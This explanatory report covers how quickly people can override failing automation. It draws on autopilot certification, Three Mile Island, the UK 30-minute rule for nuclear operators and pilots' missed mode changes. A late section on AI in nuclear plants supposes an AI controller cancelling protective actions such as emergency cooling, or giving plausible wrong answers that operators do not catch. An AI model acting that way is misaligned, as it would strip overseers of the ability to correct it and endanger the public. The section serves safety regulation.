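The three-second delay is older than the 1968 guidance. Testers had been counting it from when an accelerometer or similar instrument detected the aircraft's response. Pilots have no such instrument in normal flight, so the FAA changed the starting point to when the pilot recognized the fault. It considered delays of three seconds, and one second on approach, reasonable because operating procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the autopilot at all times. The delay is shorter on approach because pilots are supposed to watch more closely then. The 1968 guidance gives no measurements to support either number.

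Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, looked into where these delays came from. They cite a 1983 article for the claim that no studies supported the delays, though someone had suggested to them that the data came from tests of airline pilots at an Air Force base in the 1960s. They then ran two simulator experiments with light-aircraft pilots, because the certification tests for light aircraft used the same delays. Testers generally allowed one second to detect an obvious failure and three more to respond.

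In the first experiment, 29 pilots faced several faults, including one that rolled the aircraft at 6 degrees per second. The 18 who responded by immediately disconnecting the autopilot did so an average of 5.9 seconds after the failure began, and the slowest took 11.8 seconds. Ten others first overpowered the autopilot or steered through it, and took an average of 26 seconds to disconnect it. In the second experiment, a faster roll produced faster responses. Half of the 24 pilots disconnected the autopilot within 3.1 seconds and almost 80% did so within five seconds, but the slowest took 43 seconds.

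The most dangerous fault was a trim motor that drove the nose down. At first the autopilot hid the problem by holding the elevator against the trim. Thirteen of the 24 pilots were about to hit the ground or had exceeded the aircraft's speed limit by the time the simulator stopped. A warning tone made no detectable difference, but the groups were too small to rule out an effect.

Beringer and Harris also found no reliable difference in response time between pilots who met a trim failure on approach and pilots who met it in a climb, and suggested that the FAA consider dropping the shorter approach delay. Their results show how much response times vary between pilots and between failures. They don't show that airline crews are equally slow, because the participants flew alone in a simulator that did not move, and those in the second experiment had gone a median of three years without autopilot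 training. A fixed three-second delay is a condition of the test, whereas Haworth and colleagues recommend using the 95th percentile of measured crew times for low-speed alerts.

Starting the count when the pilot recognizes a failure also leaves out much of the danger when the failure is slow. The FAA policy statement *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation* describes an airliner that rolled into a steep bank while cruising at 31,000 feet. The crew found out only after warning lights for the navigation system led them to check their instruments. The aircraft lost nearly 10,000 feet and approached the speed of sound before they recovered. Investigators found that an autopilot failure could cause a roll almost too slow to feel. The FAA concluded that it could not rely on crews to notice such failures from the aircraft's behavior, and asked for earlier alerts. An autopilot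 can also fail certification if nobody notices a fault in time. FAA test staff told Beringer and Harris about autopilots that were not approved after test pilots missed a fault until someone pointed it out.

### The minimum height for using an autopilot

Near the ground, a delay matters because of the height the aircraft loses before the pilot recovers. The FAA therefore has manufacturers establish a minimum use height for the autopilot on approach. On approaches without guidance to a fixed descent path, an autopilot that is not protected against failure typically has this minimum:

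H = the greater of 50 feet or 2L

L is the height lost in the worst autopilot failure that the safety analysis identified, and H is measured from the runway elevation.

Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. An aircraft is descending at 12 feet per second, or 720 feet per minute, when the autopilot pushes the nose down. The rate of descent increases by 8 feet per second every second. The pilot recognizes the failure after one second and acts one second later, so the aircraft accelerates downwards for two seconds. The pilot then pulls up at 0.5 g, which reduces the rate of descent by about 16 feet per second every second. The total height lost, from the start of the failure to the lowest point, is:

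L = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2r)

Here v is the initial rate of descent, a is the downward acceleration, T is the time before the pilot acts and r is the deceleration during the pull-up. The first two terms give the height lost before the pilot acts, and the last gives the height lost during the recovery:

L = (12 × 2) + (½ × 8 × 2²) + 28²/(2 × 16) = 24 + 16 + 24.5 = 64.5 feet

Twice this loss is 129 feet, which is more than the 50-foot minimum, so the pilots must disconnect the autopilot by 129 feet and fly the rest of the approach by hand. If the aircraft lost only 20 feet in the worst failure, the 50-foot minimum would apply.

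The assumed reaction delay has a large effect on the result:

| Delay between recognition and action | Height lost | Minimum use height |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 29 feet | 57 feet |
| 1 second | 65 feet | 129 feet |
| 2 seconds | 113 feet | 225 feet |
| 3 seconds | 173 feet | 345 feet |

Doubling the height loss leaves a margin for slower pilots, but doesn't double their time, because the aircraft descends faster the longer they wait. If the failure starts at exactly 129 feet, the pilot has to act within 3.3 seconds to avoid reaching runway level. The test assumed two seconds, so the extra 64.5 feet give the pilot only 1.3 seconds more. About half of the light-aircraft pilots in the second experiment by Beringer and Harris took longer than 3.1 seconds to disconnect the autopilot after the fast roll. An airline pilot on approach should be quicker, with hands near the controls and a colleague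 watching, but the margin is still small.

The rule requires the autopilot to be off where an override would come too late. In the example, it is already off below 129 feet, so the pilot never has to notice an autopilot failure there. The manufacturer can work out this height before the aircraft carries passengers. But the pilot has to fly the last part of the approach by hand, and can make mistakes too.

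On approaches with guidance to a fixed descent path, such as a radio beam, the minimum use height is the height at which the worst failure would take the aircraft just down to a safety line. In the 1968 version, the FAA draws this line from 15 feet above the beginning of the runway, rising one foot for every 29 feet of distance from the runway. A standard three-degree descent path crosses the same point at 50 feet and rises more steeply, about one foot in 19. The path is therefore 35 feet above the line at the start of the runway and about 71 feet above it 2,000 feet before the runway.

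A manufacturer can get a lower minimum height for autopilot use by making failures less harmful. If an autopilot's failures barely disturb the flight path, the minimum on approaches without vertical guidance is typically about 50 feet. For landings in poor visibility, aircraft can use several autopilots at once, so that a failure in one has little or no effect on the path. The autopilots can then stay on close to the ground because safety no longer depends on a quick override.

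Similar limits have applied away from the runway. The 2008 text of the FAA's *Minimum altitudes for use of autopilot*, a US operating rule for large aircraft, generally prohibited autopilot use below 500 feet above the terrain or twice the height loss listed in the flight manual, whichever was higher. If the manual listed a loss of 300 feet, for example, the limit was 600 feet. The FAA's *Minimum Altitudes for Use of Autopilots* has since revised the minimums for airliners to suit newer autopilots.

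### When the automation overrules or rescues the pilot

Some aircraft have automatic protections that take priority over the pilot's commands. On an Airbus A330, the pilot's sidestick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces. If the wings meet the oncoming air at too steep an angle, known as a high angle of attack, the aircraft may stall. The computers prevent this by lowering the nose, even if the pilot is pulling back. This protects the aircraft when a pilot responds late or wrongly, but the computers can also lower the nose when faulty sensor data falsely indicates a high angle of attack.

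On October 7, 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet near Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending false spikes in the angle of attack. The flight control computers could filter out most spikes, but not two that arrived 1.2 seconds apart, and the computers pushed the nose down abruptly. The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but at first this seemed to have no effect. The aircraft lost 650 feet before he recovered, and less than three minutes later it pitched down again and lost another 400. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured.

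The autopilot was already off, so the disconnect button could not help. The captain could not have prevented the first pitch-down by reacting faster either, because he had no warning and the computers briefly had priority over his sidestick. False angle-of-attack data also triggered the automatic nose-down commands in the 737 MAX accidents.

Automatic ground collision avoidance leaves the pilot in control for much longer. The US Air Force began using it on F-16 fighters in 2014. The system continually calculates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the path is about to come too close to the ground, the system performs the maneuver itself. It waits until then to avoid interfering with pilots who are flying low on purpose. A pilot in control will normally have pulled up by then, and can still override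 the system if it acts.

The system doesn't have to allow time for a person to recognize the danger and react. Of the four delays that make up the time required, only the aircraft's response and a short computing delay remain, so the system can still act when it is too late for a person to respond.

By 2019, the system had been credited with saving eight pilots and seven F-16s. We can't tell from that count how many of the pilots would have pulled up in time on their own, but some almost certainly would not have. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor, flying nearby, repeatedly told him over the radio to recover but could not control the student's aircraft. The system rolled the F-16 upright and pulled it out of the dive.

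Ground collision avoidance also depends on accurate data, and an error in the aircraft's position or the terrain map could cause a needless pull-up. A fighter pilot strapped into an ejection seat would probably come to little harm, but on an airliner like the Qantas A330, the same maneuver could injure anyone not wearing a seat belt.

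## How nuclear plants decide which actions are left to operators

The F-16's collision avoidance system acts when the pilot has run out of time. Nuclear plants have automatic protection for the same reason, but their regulators also worry about operators acting too soon. In the first minutes of an accident, an operator may have time to flip a switch but not to understand what has gone wrong. Regulators therefore restrict which protective actions designers may leave to operators and which automatic actions operators may cancel.

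### How operators cut back the cooling at Three Mile Island

Shortly after 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Without that water, the steam generators carried less heat away from the reactor's coolant, which heated up and expanded. The rising pressure opened a relief valve on top of the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that keeps the coolant at the right pressure. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. The fuel still produced about 6% of its earlier heat.

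The relief valve should have closed again 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open and coolant kept escaping. A control room light showed that the electric power that had opened the valve was off. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed.

| Time after the first pump stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 seconds | The control rods drop into the core |
| 13 seconds | The relief valve sticks open |
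| 48 seconds | The water level in the pressurizer starts to rise while the pressure keeps falling |
| 2 minutes | Two emergency cooling pumps start automatically |
| About 4½ minutes | An operator shuts down one of these pumps and cuts back the other |
| 5½ minutes | Coolant in the reactor starts to boil |
| About 1 hour 15 minutes | The operators switch off two of the four main coolant pumps, which are shaking violently |
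| About 1 hour 40 minutes | They switch off the other two, which ends the forced flow of water through the core |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | They close a backup valve and stop the leak |
| About 3 hours 20 minutes | They turn emergency cooling back up, but only for 18 minutes |

The emergency pumps worked as intended and delivered about 1,000 gallons a minute. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, reduced this to less than 100 because the rising level in the pressurizer made him think the pumps were adding too much water. The operators had learned to treat a high level there as a sign that the whole system had plenty of water. Their instructors had also taught them never to let the system fill completely, because that makes the pressure hard to control and can cause damage.

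With the relief valve open, however, the level was misleading. The pressure fell so far that coolant in the reactor boiled, and the steam pushed water out and up into the pressurizer. The level rose while the core was losing its cooling, and the operators responded by draining more water.

Other instruments pointed to a leak, but the crew could explain them away. The drain pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure treated 200°F as a sign of an open valve. But the pipe had often been close to 200°F because of a small leak, and the shift supervisor thought the extra heat was left over from the valve's brief opening. About 100 alarms went off within minutes. Craig Faust, another operator, later said, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The crew had also never seen a high water level together with low pressure, in the plant or in the simulator.

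The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that full emergency cooling would have prevented the core damage even with the relief valve stuck open. Without it, as much as two-thirds of the core was above the water by 6:48 a.m.

The crew overrode the cooling too early, cutting it back within minutes, before they understood the accident. They then closed the backup valve too late, after 2 hours and 22 minutes, when the water had already fallen below the top of the core. The formula for late responses would have put their chance of being late near zero, because they had well over an hour to find the leak, but they kept the wrong explanation for hours.

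The President's Commission looked at what had confused the operators, whereas other investigators had put the accident down to operator error. The Commission agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not consider their error the fundamental cause.

### The 30-minute rule

In the UK, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects automatic systems to handle the early part of an accident. According to its guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (NS-TAST-GD-010, 2024), if a fault needs a protective action within about 30 minutes, the action should start automatically. No human action should be necessary for about 30 minutes after that.

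The rule affects the size of the equipment as well as its controls. Suppose an emergency pump starts automatically but empties its water tank in ten minutes, and an operator must then connect another. The plant would need a larger tank or an automatic connection to comply.

The guide divides a fault into stages to show when a plant may count on its operators. The times in this example are invented:

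| Point | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The plant needs a protective action | 0 minutes |
| T1 | The control room shows the operators that it does | 1 minute |
| Tp | The operators have probably noticed and diagnosed the fault and are ready to act | 13 minutes |
| T2 | The plant may start to count on manual action | 31 minutes |
| Tc | The operators have probably finished the action | 36 minutes |
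| T3 | The last moment at which the safety system can start and still protect the plant | 45 minutes |
| T4 | The plant is in a safe state | 60 minutes |

The 30 minutes run from T1 to T2. The operators in the example are probably ready to act at 13 minutes, but the plant's owner can't count on them until 31. The action takes five minutes, so the plant passes because they finish at 36 minutes, nine minutes before the deadline at T3.

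Suppose that T3 is at 25 minutes. The operators could probably still act in time, because they would be ready at 13 minutes and finished at 18. But the plant would still fail the thirty-minute requirement, so its designers would have to automate the action or change the plant so that the deadline comes later. Meeting the requirement doesn't always give operators enough time either. If T3 is at 45 minutes and they need until minute 42 to diagnose the fault, which is then T2, they finish at 47, two minutes too late.

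ONR counts the 30 minutes from when the control room shows that the plant needs protection. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association, whose guidance ONR treats as good practice, counts from the event that caused the fault. If an instrument takes ten minutes to reveal a leak, the European rule leaves the operators 20 minutes and ONR's leaves them 30. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 for those elsewhere in the plant. ONR has no 60-minute rule. When the control room sends someone to a valve, ONR wants at least 30 minutes for the diagnosis, plus time to pass on the message, walk to the valve and carry out the action.

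The 30-minute figure is a design principle, and ONR admits that it does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. Such an analysis would produce a different number for each event and plant. ONR reasons that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms without a clear picture of the plant. Designing the equipment to work without operator action for the first half hour reduces the harm those mistakes can do.

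The rule is therefore a poor predictor of whether a particular crew will act too late. A crew might be reliable after eight minutes, or still be wrong after two hours, as at Three Mile Island. But a designer can apply the rule before anyone has hired a crew, as with Bainbridge's advice to automate responses to the fastest failures. Plants must still analyze each operator action they rely on, including whether a short delay could suddenly make the outcome much worse. ONR also warns that time may not be the most important influence on how well operators perform.

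The 30-minute rule applies to the faults that engineers design the plant to withstand. To assess overall accident risk, analysts instead use their best estimate of when operators would act. The rule also doesn't cover actions to limit a severe accident, though ONR wants inspectors to treat claims about early action in those conditions with considerable caution.

### Why operators may start protection but not cancel it

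Under ONR's principles, operators may start a protective action themselves, for example by shutting the reactor down before the automatic system does if they see trouble coming. If a safety system fails to start or doesn't work properly, they may step in during the first 30 minutes to get it working or to bring the plant to a safe state by other means. But they should not be able to switch off or turn down a safety system that is working correctly while the protection signal for it is still active.

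This restriction is more relevant to Three Mile Island than the 30 minutes are. The emergency cooling there started automatically and would have protected the core without help, but the operators were able to turn it down. Under ONR's principle, they could not have done so while a signal that triggers cooling, such as low coolant pressure, was still present.

The restriction relies on the signal being right, and on Qantas flight 72 the signal was wrong. A needless reactor shutdown does far less harm than that aircraft's sudden dives, so temporarily taking the decision away from operators risks less harm. This argument doesn't apply to a system whose protective action can itself cause serious harm.

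Operators can help a failed safety system only if they know it has failed. ONR therefore wants the control room to show directly whether the safety system has been called on, whether it has responded correctly, and whether conditions have gone beyond what it can handle. The relief valve light at Three Mile Island did not meet this standard, because it showed the state of the valve's power supply instead of its position.

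### The crane driver and other exceptions

ONR accepts that some people can respond in much less than 30 minutes, such as a crane driver who keeps control of a load or reacts to an alarm. The driver is already operating the crane, only a few things can go wrong, and each is obvious from the driver's seat. The right response is always to stop, which is safe.

In Barshi's terms, the crane driver is in the loop, while a reactor operator who has spent the night watching stable readings is on the loop. The driver also has almost nothing to diagnose. ONR lists further conditions that would support a faster response, including no competing tasks, all necessary equipment within reach, and clear feedback that the action has worked. A stop button alone would not be enough. If stopping left the load swinging over other workers, the driver would have to decide whether to stop, which would weaken the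 case for the exception.

In chemical facilities on nuclear sites, the right response to a fault may be to evacuate, which people can do in less than 30 minutes. For existing plants that don't meet the rule, ONR considers early manual actions case by case. The owner has to show why automation isn't reasonably practicable and that there is time to spare. The alarm must be unambiguous and the action simple, and operators must be regularly trained both in deciding to take the action and in carrying it out.

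### How US plants work out the time for manual actions

The US approach sets different times for different events. The main standard is ANSI/ANS-58.8, from the American Nuclear Society (ANS). *Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues, 1984) describes an early draft. A designer subtracts the alarm and equipment delays from the time available. If enough time remains, the designer may give the action to an operator; otherwise, it must be automatic.

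The 1994 edition puts numbers on "enough". Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, give the times for pressurized water reactors. Each operation of a control, such as closing a valve, counts as one step and adds a minute:

| Frequency of the event | Diagnosis | Action | Total for one step | Total for four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years of operation | 5 minutes | 1 minute + 1 per step | 7 minutes | 10 minutes |
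| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 minutes | 3 minutes + 1 per step | 14 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Less than once in 100 years | 20 minutes | 5 minutes + 1 per step | 26 minutes | 29 minutes |

Rarer events get more time because operators know the procedures less well and are under more stress. The numbers come from simulator measurements in 1984 and represent the 95% level. At Three Mile Island, Frederick cut back the cooling after about four and a half minutes, less than the shortest diagnosis time in the table.

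Whether an action can be left to operators can depend heavily on how an analyst classifies the event. Lee and colleagues compare assumptions about a break in the letdown line, a pipe that carries coolant out of the reactor system. Analysts for several Korean plants assumed that operators would act after 30 minutes. Analysts for the American design those plants were based on classed the break as a rarer event, yet the NRC accepted an assumption of 10 minutes. The standard gives 7 or 14 minutes, depending on the event's class.

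Lee and colleagues, who work for a company that designs Korean plants, consider it too pessimistic to assume that operators do nothing for 30 minutes. The longer the assumed delay, the worse the calculated accident becomes and the less margin the plant appears to have. ONR is deliberately pessimistic so that designers have to provide equipment that can handle an accident without operators for longer.

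Kozinsky and colleagues raised a different objection after comparing simulator runs with real events. They concluded that operators need enough time to be reliable, but that having it doesn't guarantee reliability. They proposed a computer model that simulates how operators detect a fault, process the information, act and recover from errors. Its predictions broadly matched plant records for a relief valve failure, but they thought the model needed more extensive testing. The standard still focuses on time. Its current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate and keep track of the time required for manual actions.

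### Demonstrating an action with time to spare

The NRC looks for a timed demonstration of actions that people take outside the control room after a fire, such as opening a valve by hand because fire has damaged its cables. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852), the NRC's 2007 guidance for its staff, defines an action as feasible if people can complete it in the time available, and as reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly under varying conditions. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown only that the action is feasible.

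NUREG-1852 counts the time available from the cue to act, so any delay before the cue has to be subtracted first. A crew then carries out as much of the action as it safely can while someone times it. The action will usually be easier in this demonstration than in a real fire, when the crew might face smoke, a locked door, a stiff valve or a colleague on the far side of the plant. Crews also differ in strength, memory and response to stress. The plant therefore has to show that there is extra time for these problems and for recovering from a mistake.

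In an invented example, a pump will fail 40 minutes after the fire alarm, and a crew takes 25 minutes to open the necessary valve in a demonstration. Putting on breathing equipment could add four minutes, finding another route three, and having a slower crew five. That brings the total to 37 minutes, with three to spare. But if a hotter fire could destroy the pump in 35 minutes, the crew could be two minutes too late, so the action is feasible but not reliable.

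A plant can also save time by not requiring operators to diagnose equipment damage before they act. NRC staff distinguish reactive actions, which operators take after noticing that equipment has malfunctioned, from preventive actions, which the procedure requires as soon as operators have confirmed and located a fire. If operators close a valve every time there is such a fire, they don't have to work out whether the fire has damaged it.

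The guidance has limits even for fires. If only tens of minutes are available and the action is complicated, the uncertainties may be too large for a simple pass-or-fail judgment. A demonstration also tests people who already know what to do. It would have shown that the Three Mile Island crew could close the backup valve in time, but they didn't know they needed to.

### The failure rates the NRC assumed

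In 1982, the NRC estimated what it would gain by requiring plants to automate more actions. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, the agency assumed that automatic safety controls would fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators would fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful early period and about once in 1,000 later.

On these assumptions, replacing an operator with automatic controls reduces failures by a factor of 100 early in an accident, but only by a factor of 10 later. This fits ONR's reasoning that early actions are the most important to automate, but it isn't independent evidence for the 30-minute rule, because the NRC's rates were also assumptions. The rates also don't show when operators stop being under stress, so a designer can't use them to decide whether to wait 10 minutes or 30.

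The NRC assumed that operators performed 10% of the early emergency actions and half of the later ones. New rules would automate half of the operators' early actions and a fifth of their later ones, at a cost of about $72 million across 143 plants. The NRC gave the issue medium priority and acknowledged that a more detailed analysis could raise or lower the benefit-to-cost ratio by a factor of 10 to 100.

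NRC staff eventually resolved the issue without new requirements. They considered other changes sufficient, including better training, simulators that match each plant, and symptom-based emergency procedures. These procedures tell operators how to respond to signs such as falling pressure without first identifying the cause. They address the mistake at Three Mile Island more directly than a longer waiting period would, because a crew that has misdiagnosed the problem can still respond correctly to the pressure.

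### Whether the rules apply to AI

AI is already in use at many nuclear plants, mostly outside reactor control. Nearly all of the 94 US reactors could bring AI into their operations in 2026, and most did, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). One product is a virtual assistant for the industry. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (April 2026) reported only limited examples worldwide of AI in operational use, particularly in support of safety-related functions.

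The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checked whether its regulations and more than 500 guides can cover AI. In November 2026, it still described the framework on its website as generally sufficient, with some areas that may need clarification. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria* notes that the framework does not explicitly address AI or autonomous control, but that its requirements for digital systems apply.

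Nuclear Engineering International reports that the check found possible gaps in 71 guides. Some guides assume that a person will carry out an action that an AI system could now perform. Most of the regulations themselves require only that the action be completed, whether by a person or a machine. It is also unclear whether operators should still train on the functions an AI system has taken over, and whether the system would need a switch that hands control back to them. The US rules therefore leave open whether anyone must be able to override an AI controller.

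In the UK, ONR worked with industry on two trial cases in which AI would interpret images. ONR found no fundamental reason why either case would conflict with existing regulation, but this is not a formal regulatory position. ONR wants to move gradually towards uses with more autonomy and more serious consequences if they fail. CND Salisbury's *AI & Nuclear Regulation* (2025) reports that in September 2025 ONR was reviewing the principles behind the 30-minute rule, so they could change too.

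As written, the 30-minute rule depends on how fast a fault develops, not on its cause. If an AI controller could cause a fast fault, the plant would presumably need automatic protection against it, just as it would for a broken valve. It is less clear whether the ban on cancelling protection covers AI systems, because it applies to "operators or other facility personnel" and an AI system is neither. But letting an AI system turn off emergency cooling would defeat the purpose of the ban.

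AI failures may also be hard to fit into the timeline from T0 to T4. The operators' 30 minutes start at T1, when the control room shows that the plant needs protection. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a report for ONR, warns that an AI system can produce an answer that is wrong but plausible. The error may go unnoticed until it affects other parts of the plant, so regulators can't assume that an operator will intervene. A plant could meet the 30-minute rule even if T1 comes too late for its operators to use those 30 minutes.

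The consultancy Adelard rates an AI system's risk by how much it can do on its own and by how serious and detectable its failures are. A system that only informs or advises is generally a lower risk than one that acts, though bad advice about a critical decision could still be dangerous. Adelard recommends working out how to assess systems with limited control before attempting fully autonomous ones, and thinks AI may be unsuitable for some safety-critical functions.

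One way to use AI despite these problems is to keep it out of the protection system. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) discusses a machine-learning program that controls the water level in a tank. Engineers can restrict its inputs and outputs, test it for that one task, and rely on a separate safety system if it fails. Bye, a researcher at the Halden project in Norway, doesn't think emergency shutdown systems are ready for AI, since the nuclear industry has been wary of using even ordinary digital technology in them.

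With this arrangement, the conventional system shuts the reactor down in a fast fault, so nobody has to override the AI quickly. Operators would still have to deal with slower faults, and Bye questions whether they will be able to step in after a long time spent only monitoring. Bye suggests having the AI mix good and bad advice at random so that operators have to keep checking it, but concedes this may be too wild.

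## Why supervisors notice a failure late

Nobody can override a failure they haven't noticed. On Asiana 214, all three pilots apparently missed the word HOLD on the display. Eye-tracking studies suggest that pilots often miss mode changes, even in a simulator where they know researchers are watching.

### How a mode changes without a command

An autopilot that changes mode to protect the aircraft can surprise its pilots. Suppose a pilot sets the autopilot of a Boeing 737-300 to climb faster than the engines can sustain. In vertical speed mode, the autopilot holds the chosen rate of climb, so the aircraft gradually loses speed. When the speed leaves the permitted range, the autopilot switches to level change mode, which restores the speed. The rate of climb can then change sharply, though nobody has touched a control. Pilots described this uncommanded change to Sarter and Woods more often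 than any other.

Pilots are also surprised when the aircraft fails to do something. In one incident from the same survey, a controller told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew complied but left the old cruise altitude in the flight management computer, and the aircraft did not start its descent at the expected point. By the time the crew began the descent themselves, the airspeed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. The computer then put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path, which triggered an air traffic control alert and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

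### Why a change on the display is easy to miss

When the mode changes, a few letters change on the flight mode annunciator. On a Boeing 747-400, as on the Asiana aircraft, a green box marks the change for ten seconds. Some of the abbreviations are nearly identical. VNAV PTH and VNAV ALT are both vertical navigation modes, but an aircraft cruising in VNAV PTH will start its planned descent by itself, while one in VNAV ALT will stay level.

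*Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) discusses a model that uses four factors to predict where people look: salience (how much something stands out), expectancy (how often it changes), effort (how hard it is to look at) and value (how much it matters to the task). The annunciator takes little effort to look at because it is on the main flight display. But its few letters don't stand out much and change far less often than the airspeed and altitude nearby. Its value depends on what the pilot knows, and a pilot who doesn't know that VNAV ALT prevents the descent has no particular reason to check for it.

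In the eye-tracking studies that Mumaw and colleagues reviewed, pilots on automated approaches spent 2% to 5% of their time looking at the annunciator and 11% to 31% looking at the attitude indicator, which shows the aircraft's pitch and bank. In a study of go-arounds, A320 pilots looked at the annunciator 16% of the time, probably because they expected several modes to change.

Supervisors have more trouble knowing when to look if they can't see the automation's calculations. In the survey by Mauro and colleagues, 83% of pilots could explain why an autopilot had overshot the radio beam leading to the runway after a sharp turn, which can also happen to a person flying by hand. Only 29% could explain why an aircraft had failed to follow a change of runway. That failure depends on how the flight management computer stores and connects parts of a route.

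### How Air Inter 148 descended four times too fast

Air Inter 148, an A320, crashed near Strasbourg on January 20, 1992. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people on board, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). The captain had flown 8,806 hours, but only 162 of them on the A320. The crew had planned an approach to one end of the runway, but departing traffic would have delayed them, so they accepted an approach to the other end, for which they had to set the descent themselves.

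The A320 has one knob for setting either an angle or a rate of descent. A button switches between the two modes, and both settings appear in the same window. The crew intended to descend at 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet per minute according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*. That was roughly a quarter of the actual rate.

| | Flight path angle mode | Vertical speed mode |
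|---|---|---|
| What the pilot sets | Angle in degrees | Rate in feet per minute |
| What the window showed in 1992 | -3.3 | -33 |
| Resulting descent | About 800 feet per minute | 3,300 feet per minute |
| What the window showed after a redesign | -3.3 | -3300 |

According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, investigators thought it highly probable that the crew had mistaken the mode, but they could not prove it. The crew might instead have entered the wrong number. The investigators also did not rule out a fault in the control panel, though they thought it very improbable.

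An Air Inter A320 began its descent near Strasbourg at 5,000 feet. About 30 seconds later, with the aircraft 1,000 feet above the ground, the captain said they needed to watch the descent. At almost the same moment, the first officer said they were nearly lined up with the runway. Fifteen seconds later, an automatic voice called out "two hundred" feet, and the aircraft hit a mountain at 2,620 feet. The aircraft should have been at about 4,300 feet at that point, according to RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*.

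The crew therefore had about 45 seconds from the start of the descent to impact, and the override would have taken little of that time. At 3,300 feet per minute, a pull-up of 0.5 g stops the descent in about 3.5 seconds and 95 feet. The crew would have needed more height than that because the ground was rising, but they could probably have escaped by pulling up when the captain made the remark. The three-second delay in certification tests starts when the pilot recognizes the failure, which this crew never seems to have done.

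The Commission of Investigation found that both pilots were concentrating on the horizontal path and had left the vertical path entirely to the automation. The controller's directions had put them left of the approach course, so they did have a horizontal error to correct. They had never flown together before, spoke little and omitted several required callouts. The captain had shown that he could react to a steep descent once he noticed it. Seven weeks earlier, on another A320, he saw the rate of descent reach 5,000 feet per minute and overrode the autopilot.

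A ground proximity warning might still have saved them, but Air Inter had not installed the system on its A320s. Trials of early versions in the 1970s had produced many false alarms, and France did not require the system. By 1992, about 95% of the aircraft worldwide that met the international criteria for carrying it had it installed.

The A320's displays also made the mistake hard to catch. Pilots learned to select a target on the control panel and then check it on the main flight display, but that display didn't show the target angle or rate. The Commission of Investigation recommended adding it. The Commission also asked for an unambiguous number on the panel, which later showed -3300 instead of -33, so that a pilot can notice the two extra digits without remembering which mode is active.

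### What pilots missed in the simulator

Sarter and Woods tested whether pilots could keep track of their automation. Twenty airline pilots each flew a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator, alongside an instructor. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft, and six were finishing their training for it. The researchers gave the pilots routine tasks, introduced failures and asked what the automation would do next.

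Most pilots handled the routine tasks well. But when asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. At that speed, the autothrottle would push the thrust levers forward again after the pilot pulled them back. Only five could name both important mode indications that appear during takeoff.

The researchers also switched off the glideslope, a radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Its symbols disappeared from the display the pilots were looking at, yet some pilots took several minutes to notice. Sarter and Woods, who did not time the delays precisely, concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to warn someone.

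These results show gaps in what pilots knew and expected, but not how often pilots miss a mode change when nobody asks about it. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens examined that in an eye-tracking study published in 2007. *What's it doing now* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the setup. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew a 747-400 simulator for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles, following their normal procedures and checklists. An experimenter acted as the other pilot.

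Airlines often train pilots to notice and call out every mode change. Mumaw and colleagues report how often the participants failed even to look at the new mode within 20 seconds:

| Type of mode change | Not looked at within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| The pilot selected the mode | 34% |
| The mode changed automatically, as expected | 31% |
| The mode changed automatically and was less expected | 40% |

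Pilots failed to check about a third of the modes they had just selected themselves, which is surprisingly close to the rate for uncommanded changes. Uncommanded changes are therefore only part of the problem. A pilot who presses the wrong button and doesn't check the display can be wrong about the mode from the start.

Looking at the display often wasn't enough either. Three times during each of the 20 pilots' flights, the researchers displayed a mode that was wrong for that phase of flight and left it there for several minutes. Pilots looked at 31 of these 60 false displays and called out only one as wrong. Some may have noticed the others without saying anything, or may not have known enough to see that they were wrong. They also had less reason to question the display if the aircraft was still flying normally.

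In another test, the researchers put the aircraft into VNAV ALT during cruise, a mode that would prevent it from starting its descent. Only four of the 20 pilots changed to the correct mode before the descent was due. Nine others looked at the displayed mode but did nothing. The remaining seven either did not look at it or had gaps in their eye-tracking data. Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* reports that many of the pilots who failed to descend were surprised and didn't understand why.

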